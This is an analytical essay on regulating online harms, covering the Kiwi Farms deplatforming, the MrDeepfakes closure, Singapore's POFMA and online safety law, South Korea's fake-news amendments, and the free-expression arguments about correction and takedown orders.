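Kiwi Farms shows how far private companies can go against a forum. Its members are known for harassing people and publishing their personal details. In August 2022 one of them falsely reported a Canadian transgender activist for murder, so armed police went to her home. She began campaigning for companies to stop serving the forum.

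On 3 September 2022 Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, dropped the forum Kiwi Farms, citing an immediate threat to human life. A Russian competitor took over but withdrew two days later. Several more companies then dropped the forum, including some of the few that carry traffic between large parts of the internet. Kiwi Farms went completely offline for about a week in September and again in late October, then returned and stayed online.

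*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) draws on about 10 million public posts copied from the forum over several years, along with posts from the forum's Telegram channels and its main rival. By the end of 2022, the forum's posts, active users and traffic had each fallen by about half. Around 87% of casual users had left, but half of the core members stayed. Some activity moved to Telegram during the outages. The disruption also attracted newcomers, whose posts became more toxic during their first weeks.

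A drop by half is a better result than Britain's fines have produced, and it was so sudden that the disruption almost certainly caused it. But the data end about two months after the second outage, so they cannot show whether the casual users later came back.

Achieving this also took a frightening incident, international news coverage and about ten companies. Vu and colleagues observe that the companies gave in to public pressure after resisting governments in the past. A Singapore regulator writing to them about one nude image would have far less influence. If the victim sues, the Singapore bill also lets courts make orders against third parties, which might help where a host has an office in the country.

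Cutting off payments had less effect on Kiwi Farms. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal all stopped serving the forum in 2016, but its activity did not fall overall. Pressure on payment firms should work better against nudify services, which sell a product, than against a forum that volunteers run.

Vu and colleagues conclude that court orders against one supplier after another are unlikely to achieve much unless the authorities can arrest, restrain or deter the people who maintain the forum. Telegram became willing to answer the South Korean police after its founder was arrested in France, which is consistent with this conclusion.

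### MrDeepfakes and Anthony Rotondo

MrDeepfakes was one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a forum on the same subject. Users uploaded fake videos, particularly of celebrities, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The Independent's *Massive deepfake AI porn site shutting down for good* reports that people with no public profile also appeared there. Researchers counted 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors.

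Anthony Rotondo posted fake sexual images of prominent Australian women on the site. When eSafety ordered him to remove the images, he replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident, and told the regulator to get an arrest warrant. He later returned to the country. In late 2023 he defied a Federal Court order by emailing the images to dozens of addresses, including eSafety's, and the court fined him A$25,000 for contempt. On 26 September 2025 the court ordered him to pay a further A$343,500 for the original posts.

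His case shows that a penalty on a local user can work, but that it needs a lot of luck. eSafety knew who he was, and he came back within reach of an Australian court. Most people who post on a board without accounts are neither identified nor within reach of a court. A person living in Singapore who moderates a foreign forum is easier to reach, because Singapore's law lets victims sue volunteer moderators wherever the forum's servers are.

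The penalty also came too late to affect MrDeepfakes, which had closed on 5 May 2025 with a notice that "a critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn and that lost data made it impossible to continue. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that nobody outside knew which provider had left or why.

The site may have closed because of the Take It Down Act, an American law against sharing intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent. The House of Representatives passed it a week before the closure, but no evidence confirms a link. Journalists at CBC and Bellingcat were also investigating the site, and days after it closed they identified a hospital pharmacist in Canada as a key figure behind it, before any regulator had publicly done so.

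No government has shown that it caused the site to close, so the closure is poor evidence that any of the measures in the table works.

### Where the users went

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites: 4chan's request board and two large pornographic sites that they chose not to name. For each deepfake section, they weighted other kinds of pornography on the same site to build a comparison that closely tracked the section before 28 April 2025, when the House passed the Act. They used any later gap between the two to estimate the combined effect of the new law and the closure.

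The request board on 4chan received about 3,300 more posts a week than its comparison. The deepfake section of one unnamed site gained 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week. On a second unnamed site, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts a week, while the sections for older kinds of fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. In five of seven tests, the deepfake sections diverged from their comparisons more than any ordinary section did.

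The paper attributes this to users moving from one site to another. Its data are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, because they count posts and do not track individual users. On the first unnamed site, the rise began in mid-March, before either event. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes its earlier trend hard to project. Image generators were also improving quickly in 2025. That would have increased AI-made pornography but not the ordinary kinds in the comparison, and could have produced a similar gap even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

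The increase also looks too large for migration alone. An extra 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks comes to about 2,550 on one site, more than the total number of people researchers had counted posting on MrDeepfakes. Some may have been former viewers who started to post, but much of the rise was more likely new demand, which the closure did little to slow.

The closure of MrDeepfakes still helped the women in its videos by removing copies that strangers could easily find. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those videos people have since uploaded elsewhere.

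The study ended before the most useful part of the Take It Down Act took effect. Since May 2026, the act has required websites built around users' posts to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, can act against those that do not. The duty does not appear to depend on where the victim lives. If it doesn't, the colleague in Singapore could send a request to an American board under US law, and a board that refused could face a regulator that can collect a penalty without a foreign court's help.

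## The free-expression arguments

The free-expression arguments concern orders that people obey, because these may correct or remove speech that is true or lawful. An order that a foreign message board ignores has little effect on speech. Critics object that officials judge disputes in which they have a stake, that vague categories deter lawful speech, and that short deadlines and one-sided penalties push companies to remove too much.

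### Ministers as judges in their own disputes

Even honest people tend to read evidence in their own favour when they have a stake in a dispute. Under POFMA, a minister can decide that a statement about their own department or conduct is false. The decision binds the publisher at once, and a court reviews it only if the publisher sues. If these premises hold, ministers' decisions are least reliable when the statement criticises the government.

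Published tallies show that many Pofma orders go to government critics. *Five years of Pofma* (Goh, 2024) counts 163 orders of all kinds up to June 2024. Alex Tan, who ran the States Times Review and other Facebook pages critical of the government, received 27. The Online Citizen and Gutzy Asia, the site its team moved to, received 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, leader of the opposition Reform Party, received 12. Together, these three account for 37% of the total. Eleven orders concerned two cabinet ministers' rental of state-owned bungalows, and officials issued 20 correction directions during the 2020 election campaign.

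The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* claims that the overwhelming majority of POFMA cases have been against politicians, independent media and activists. It gives no breakdown, and The Online Citizen is one of the most frequent recipients of POFMA directions.

Counting who receives orders cannot prove bias, because critics might publish more false claims than other people. More than a quarter of the orders Goh counted concerned Covid-19, where the government had a good reason to act quickly. Orders are also easier to use against people who can be identified. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Goh that little could be done during the pandemic about anonymous messages blaming particular races, because there was nobody to issue an order to. Ministers similarly issued no order over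 the anonymous AI videos about the prime minister.

Better evidence of bias would be a set of equally false statements from friendlier sources that ministers left alone. Hazel Poa, an opposition member of Parliament, raised this when she asked MDDI (2024) why the government approaches mainstream outlets to correct mistakes but gives others no such chance before issuing a direction. However, in 2021 the home affairs ministry did write first to eight people and a Facebook page that had misquoted the minister, K Shanmugam. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts, and only the activist Jolovan Wham received a direction.

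### The Online Citizen's inferences

In March 2026 Shanmugam issued a direction about an article that analysed his own answers in Parliament. Members had asked him about a report by the news site Declassified UK that Israeli military data included two Singapore passport holders. He replied that his ministry had no substantiated information that any Singaporean had served in the Israeli forces, and that Israel had not answered a request for information. The Online Citizen called the reply "careful, precise, and notably incomplete".

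The direction of 26 March identified six false statements in the article, among them that Shanmugam had deliberately given incomplete answers, that the government held information identifying the two people, and that it had not used POFMA against Declassified UK because the report was true. (A separate direction three days earlier, described in the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026), concerned the Attorney-General's appointment.)

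The Online Citizen's *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) argues in reply that the article drew inferences from public conduct and never claimed inside knowledge. One inference was that if the government sent Israel a formal request, it presumably had something specific to ask about. The site complied with the direction, but noted that Shanmugam had told Parliament in 2019 that views based on accurately stated facts fell outside the law.

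One of the site's arguments is weak. The site says the government contradicted itself by declaring false an article on how it had handled the report about the two passport holders, when it could not verify the report itself. But a government can know why it took no action even if it is unsure whether two people served in a foreign army.

The complaint about "deliberately" incomplete answers is stronger. A person's motive is a matter of fact, but outsiders can only infer it, and only Shanmugam knows his own. He had the power to declare that inference about him false. Even if he was right, readers had no independent reason to believe him, and an official outside his ministry could have made the same decision more credibly.

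### Does it matter if the post stays up?

The government usually replies that a correction adds information and silences nobody. The record largely supports this, since ministers have never used POFMA to order the deletion of an individual post. One activist whom Kai Xiang Teo (2021) interviewed for *Civil Society Responses to Singapore's Online "Fake News" Law* said that compliance was clear and easy and ended the matter, unlike compliance with Singapore's other speech laws.

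But the notice does affect readers. RSIS's *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 1,004 people in which more than 80% said they believed the official clarification over the original post in each of ten cases. RSIS, a school of international studies at a Singapore university, takes this as evidence that the law works. The result does suggest that notices persuade people, at least in a survey about the law. It doesn't show whether the notices were right, and an incorrect notice that 80% of readers believe does more harm than one they ignore.

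In an experiment in Singapore, Su (2025, *Fake News Labels and Public Opinion in Nondemocracies*) found that government "fake news" labels lowered agreement with opposition posts that relied on evidence, especially among government supporters. A label can therefore make a critic less persuasive without removing any of the post.

### What the Court of Appeal decided in 2021

The other reply is that the courts make the final decision. The leading case joined two appeals, by The Online Citizen and by the Singapore Democratic Party (SDP), an opposition party. Two High Court judges had disagreed on who bore the burden of proof. The judge in the SDP's case put it on the minister, partly because the state holds most of the information, while the judge in The Online Citizen's case put it on the publisher.

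In *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), the Singapore Court of Appeal settled how the burden of proof is divided. The publisher must first show a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion that the direction is wrong, for example with some evidence that the statement was true. The minister must then answer that case, and the court decides which side is more probably right. In *Giving Substance to Singapore's Fake News Law* (2021), the legal scholar Marcus Teo regards the publisher's burden as low and attaches more importance to the court's insistence that ministers explain why they consider a statement false. Singapore gives citizens no general right to official information, so without those reasons a publisher would often have nothing to argue against.

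The court also set out five questions for judging a direction, which the Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* explains:

1. What did the minister mean by the false statement that the direction identifies?
2. Does the post contain that statement, as an appreciable part of its audience in Singapore would reasonably read it?
3. Would a reasonable person take the statement as fact?
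4. Is it false?
5. Has it reached at least one person in Singapore?

The judges answer all five questions themselves and do not defer to the minister on whether something is fact or opinion, which protects commentary better than the Act's wording suggests. The second question protects writers much less, because one false reading is enough even if other readings are also reasonable. A carefully worded claim can therefore receive a correction because of how less careful readers understand it. For example, the SDP had written of "a rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals losing their jobs. The minister acted against the claim that the number was rising, and the court accepted that enough readers would take it that way.

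The SDP won its challenge over a graphic that showed falling "local" employment. The minister had read "local" to include permanent residents, but the judges thought readers would take it to mean only citizens, since the post referred to home-grown Singaporeans. They set aside the half of one direction that dealt with the graphic.

The Online Citizen lost its case over a report of a Malaysian group's claim that prison officers in Singapore kicked prisoners' necks if the rope broke during a hanging. The site had attributed the claim and asked the ministry for comment, but the court held that a neutral report of an allegation can still contain a false statement of fact, and the site had offered no evidence that the claim was true. This part of the ruling is hard on journalists, who often report serious allegations before anyone can prove them. The government also holds most of the evidence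 of what happens in an execution chamber.

The court held that a correction direction does not restrict the constitutional right to free speech, because publishers can leave the post up and say that they are challenging the direction. The court also held that, even if a direction did restrict speech, protecting public order would justify the restriction. Marcus Teo finds the first holding unconvincing. Publishers must print that the post "contains a false statement of fact", not that the government believes it does, so they are asserting the claim themselves. The government could meet much of this objection by adding "the government considers that" to each notice.

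The reasoning depends on the post staying online, so it would not justify an order to delete it. It also does not cover blocking a whole site, as Singapore did with MalaysiaNow. The constitutional right belongs only to citizens, so a foreign publisher probably could not rely on it.

### How many appeals succeed

Four challenges have led to well-known court rulings. Gutzy Asia's *High Court dismisses Jom's appeals against correction directions* (2023) reports on the magazine Jom's challenge, and Legal Wires summarises the SDP's second case.

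| Who challenged | Correction directions | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP, 2020–21 | 3 | Jobs lost by local professionals | Half of one direction set aside |
| The Online Citizen, 2020–21 | 1 | Alleged method of execution | Upheld |
| SDP, 2022 | 1 | A post in the 2020 election campaign | Upheld, permission to appeal refused |
| Jom, 2023 | 2 | Ministers' rental of state bungalows | Upheld |

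The courts have therefore set aside half of one of the seven directions in these cases. Those seven are about one in 20 of all correction directions. This could mean that ministers choose their targets carefully, or that suing is rarely worth the trouble. A recipient can comply in minutes, but the SDP received its directions in December 2019 and won its partial victory almost 22 months later, in October 2021. That was well after the general election, when voters might have cared about the ruling.

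The strongest argument for letting ministers decide first is that they can act quickly, which matters when a rumour closes a train station. But Goh found that orders came an average of 6.25 days after the post, although the most common gap was one day. In the slower cases, a small independent panel would have had time to read the post and the minister's reasons. Something similar already happens during elections, when permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants, take over the ministers' powers. They issued all 20 directions in the 2020 campaign, so the power was still used when ministers' subordinates held it. An independent panel, however, would need members who do not work for the government.

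### Vague categories and lawful speech

If people cannot tell what the law prohibits and breaking it is expensive, they hold back statements that a court would have protected. Nobody sees an unpublished article, so neither voters nor judges can tell what the law has kept them from reading.

South Korean journalists have objected on free-expression grounds to the Network Act amendments, which let courts award up to five times a victim's loss. The Journalists Association of Korea warned that repeated large claims could have an "unavoidable chilling effect" (Kim, *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*, 2026). Five media organisations condemned the law's hurried passage, and UNESCO said that fighting disinformation must not encourage censorship (DW, *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy*, 2026).

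Ryu Shin-hwan, a commissioner at the media regulator, gave the government's most detailed answer, which Lee (2026) quotes in *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship*. Ryu said that platforms and fact-checkers, not the state, decide whether a post is false. In January, DW had described a regulator that would itself decide which comments must come down, a common fear at the time. Ryu's account matches the rules that took effect in July.

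That answers the fear of a state censor, but International IDEA's *Lawmakers approve controversial bill targeting fake news* (2025) records critics' concern that the amendments move decisions away from the courts and give platforms a reason to remove lawful posts.

Ryu also said that public-interest reporting is exempt from the higher damages and that judges can dismiss abusive lawsuits. These are real limits, and because the law requires knowledge of the falsehood, a reporter who believed a story was true should win a lawsuit over it.

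The journalists' better argument is that a lawsuit can hurt a newsroom even if the newsroom wins. It has to hire lawyers before a judge rules that its story served the public interest, and a company that sues ten small outlets may silence some of them without winning a case. Judges can also award up to 50 million won (about US$34,000) when a loss is hard to calculate, which makes suing easier. Requiring plaintiffs to pay the newsroom's full legal costs when their cases are dismissed would help more than clearer definitions, which would not solve this problem.

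Singapore had a similar debate over OSRAA. Việt Nam News reported that Parliament voted down five broad amendments from the Workers' Party, the main opposition party, after debating for more than eight hours. Andre Low of the Workers' Party devoted his speech to evidence, fairness and oversight by judges. Other members wanted a fair comment exception, but the government instead promised guidelines with examples of when the OSC would and would not act.

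Guidelines help careful posters, but the Commissioner can change them without a vote in Parliament. A fair comment exception would have given someone who posted a harsh restaurant review an argument that an appeal panel had to answer. The exception would have constrained the OSC in the way the government feared only if the OSC had to accept every poster's claim to be commenting fairly.

### What would prove a chilling effect

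Complaints that a law chills speech are weak evidence, because the law's opponents have a reason to make them. Good evidence would show that lawful speech on the affected subjects fell after the law took effect, that similar speech outside the law's reach did not fall, and that people had not moved elsewhere. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia comes close to this standard. Views of articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped by nearly 30% after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance, and he compared them with articles on other subjects.

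Nobody has produced evidence that strong for the laws compared here, but researchers have studied POFMA in two ways. Kai Xiang Teo interviewed 17 journalists, academics and activists in late 2020. Most had become warier of publishing online. Four blamed POFMA alone, seven blamed it together with other laws, such as those on defamation, and six said it had not affected what they wrote. They feared losing credibility more than they feared fines. The sample was small and included only people who were still publishing, so it would have missed anyone the law had silenced completely.

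Su (2025), in *How Do Fake News Laws Impact Online Opposition in Nondemocratic Regimes?*, analysed 8,751 social media posts by dissidents before and after the law. After it, they wrote less about domestic policy and more about geopolitics and cross-border campaigns, and their political posts became more neutral in tone. The tone did not change further after the government labelled a particular dissident's post as false.

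This is the best evidence of a chilling effect so far, and it fits the theory that the law's existence matters more than any single order. But the pandemic began within months of POFMA, and Singapore held an election in 2020, either of which could have changed what activists wrote about. A more neutral tone might also mean activists were checking their facts more carefully, which is what the government wanted. Alton Chua, a communication scholar, told Goh that he could not tell whether ministers had spared academics or academics had censored themselves.

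Researchers have a better opportunity to test for a chilling effect in South Korea. If the law chills speech, channels just over the audience threshold for the higher damages should have started naming fewer politicians and companies since July 2026 than otherwise similar channels just under it. Some channels might also try to stay under the threshold. YouTube data would be enough for a first test.

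### Deadlines and one-sided penalties

A company that leaves an illegal post online risks a fine or a lawsuit, while one that deletes a lawful post usually risks only annoying a user. Checking a post properly takes time and staff, so if the deadline is short, the cheapest policy is to delete any post that might be illegal.

France's Constitutional Council accepted most of this reasoning in June 2020, when it struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal content such as hate speech, with fines of up to €1.25 million. The council objected that platforms would have to judge legality within the deadline and without a court, and would therefore remove posts whether or not they were illegal.

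On their face, EU figures support the claim that platforms remove too much. According to the European Commission, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years after the DSA fully applied, and platforms reversed almost 30% of them, or about 50 million. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about posts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

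These figures show that platforms make many mistakes, but they are weak evidence about deadlines. The DSA sets no deadline in hours for ordinary notices, and nearly all of these removals enforced a company's own rules, often by automated filter. People also contest the decisions that look most wrong, so the reversal rate among all removals must be far lower. Some dispute bodies rule for the user by default if the platform does not supply the post, which inflates the 52% figure.

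In a 2024 study, The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank, examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Depending on the country and platform, between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful. But page owners and commenters can also delete comments, and the think tank could not tell who had deleted these.

Germany once had the kind of deadline that critics fear. From 2018, its Network Enforcement Act gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal posts, with fines of up to €50 million. In the first half of that year, Facebook removed about 21% of the posts reported under the Act, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. These shares should have been much higher if the platforms had deleted posts whenever they were in doubt. However, the companies had plenty of lawyers, so their removal rates may not show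 how a volunteer who moderates a Singapore chat group without a lawyer would respond.

Singapore's rules would give moderators more reason to remove lawful posts than Germany's did, because some deadlines are as short as six hours and a poster whose lawful comment is removed has no matching claim. Requiring large services to give posters reasons and hear their appeals would add little work, since most already do both in Europe under the DSA.

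### The post about Teddy Cook

Regulators can also make wrong decisions, and the best-documented example is Australian. In February 2024 Chris Elston, a Canadian who campaigns against gender treatment for minors, posted on X about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man whom the World Health Organization had appointed to an expert panel. Elston called Cook a woman and suggested that people like him belonged in psychiatric wards. In March eSafety ordered X to remove the post as adult cyber abuse, with a possible penalty of A$782,500. X blocked the post in Australia, and both X and Elston asked for a review.

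On 1 July 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the notice. The Online Safety Act 2021 allows such a notice only if an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that the poster probably intended to cause serious harm. The tribunal found the post offensive but consistent with views that Elston had often expressed without malice, so it did not meet the test.

Elston's case supports both sides. Australia's high threshold protected his speech, and an independent body corrected the regulator's decision. But this took over 15 months, and Elston had the backing of a wealthy platform and a legal advocacy group. Someone with few followers and no such backing would probably have given up.

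The same post would be easier to remove in Singapore if its target lived there, because insulting material can count as harassment and the OSC only has to suspect harassment. Elston's argument that he was commenting on a public appointment would be only one factor for the Commissioner to weigh.

### Objections from Washington

The US government has adopted these arguments, mainly on behalf of American companies and users. After South Korea passed its amendments, Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, wrote that they endangered technology cooperation. She preferred giving victims "civil remedies" to giving regulators a licence for censorship, according to Kim. But Korean journalists most fear the law's fivefold damages, which are a civil remedy, so removing the regulatory powers Rogers objects to would do little for them.

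The State Department's strategic plan of January 2026 threatens visa and financial sanctions over foreign restrictions on speech, DW reported. A month earlier, the department had barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the DSA; the two leaders of the German victims' group HateAid; and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Breton had held public power, but the other four work for private groups that report or study online content, so punishing them for that work is itself a restriction on speech.

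American pressure is a poor guide to whether a foreign rule is justified, because it depends on which companies and users the rule affects. It also does not extend to rules on sexual images. The Take It Down Act, the American law on non-consensual sexual images, sets a 48-hour deadline for removal, protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and has no special penalty for people who send false requests. It therefore creates the same one-sided incentives to remove material that critics find in foreign laws.

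### Sexual deepfakes

All three arguments are much weaker for a realistic fake nude of a private person. The official deciding the case needs to know whether the picture shows the complainant and whether she agreed to it, and the complainant can usually answer both questions. The official does not have to rule on a political claim, the government is not a party, and no minister gains from the result.

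"Sexual deepfake" is also a clearer category than "false" or "insulting". As the Grok images showed, someone making a deepfake may be unsure whether a picture of a person in a bikini counts, but few people post fake nudes of a colleague believing the law might protect them. If uncertainty deters someone from making a borderline picture, the public loses very little.

Wrongly removing a fabricated intimate image does little harm to free expression, because the image contains no information about the person it shows and news reports can describe it without reprinting it. A genuine intimate photograph, by contrast, can be news. In 2021 a California judge dismissed former congresswoman Katie Hill's lawsuit over published images because they concerned her conduct in office.

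Some risk to free expression remains, because filters and hurried moderators can delete sex education, art, breastfeeding pictures or the work of adult performers who consented, and an ex-partner or a rival can lie in a complaint. Politicians can also try to stretch the category of intimate images. When Donald Trump urged Congress to pass the Take It Down Act in March 2025, he added, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", claiming that nobody was treated worse online. Weeks earlier, screens at a government office in Washington had shown an AI video of him kissing Elon Musk's feet. The video was humiliating, but it was obviously political satire, and no definition of an intimate image should cover it.

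These risks justify an easy way to contest a removal while the picture stays offline, but not making the victim wait for a court.

### Can one order system handle both?

Singapore's Commissioner will be able to act on false or reputation-damaging statements once the Act's provisions on the remaining harms take effect. The threshold will be the same "reason to suspect" that applies to fake nudes, and recipients will have the same route of appeal. A private person's complaint can already involve a political story, as happened with the TikTok post linking a woman to a politician's resignation.

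Australia also has one agency, eSafety, regulate both intimate images and other abuse of adults, but applies its serious harm test only to the latter. The tribunal's decision to overturn the notice about Cook did not affect eSafety's power over sexual deepfakes. One regulator can therefore handle both if the test becomes stricter as the speech gets closer to politics.

For the OSC, that would mean keeping the low threshold for intimate images and child abuse material. Before acting on a false or damaging statement, it should hear from the poster if it can reach them, and the poster should be able to appeal to a judge. Parliament could make these changes before the rules on the remaining harms take effect, while no complaints depend on those rules.

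Non-sexual deepfakes are the hardest to classify. Section 16 of OSRAA would cover fake videos of both an accountant confessing to theft and a minister announcing a tax rise. The accountant needs help within hours and has no newspaper willing to print a denial, while the minister can use a press office and POFMA. South Korea already treats public figures differently when they sue over false information. Singapore could do the same by sending office-holders' complaints about deepfakes to a court and leaving the OSC to handle everyone else's.
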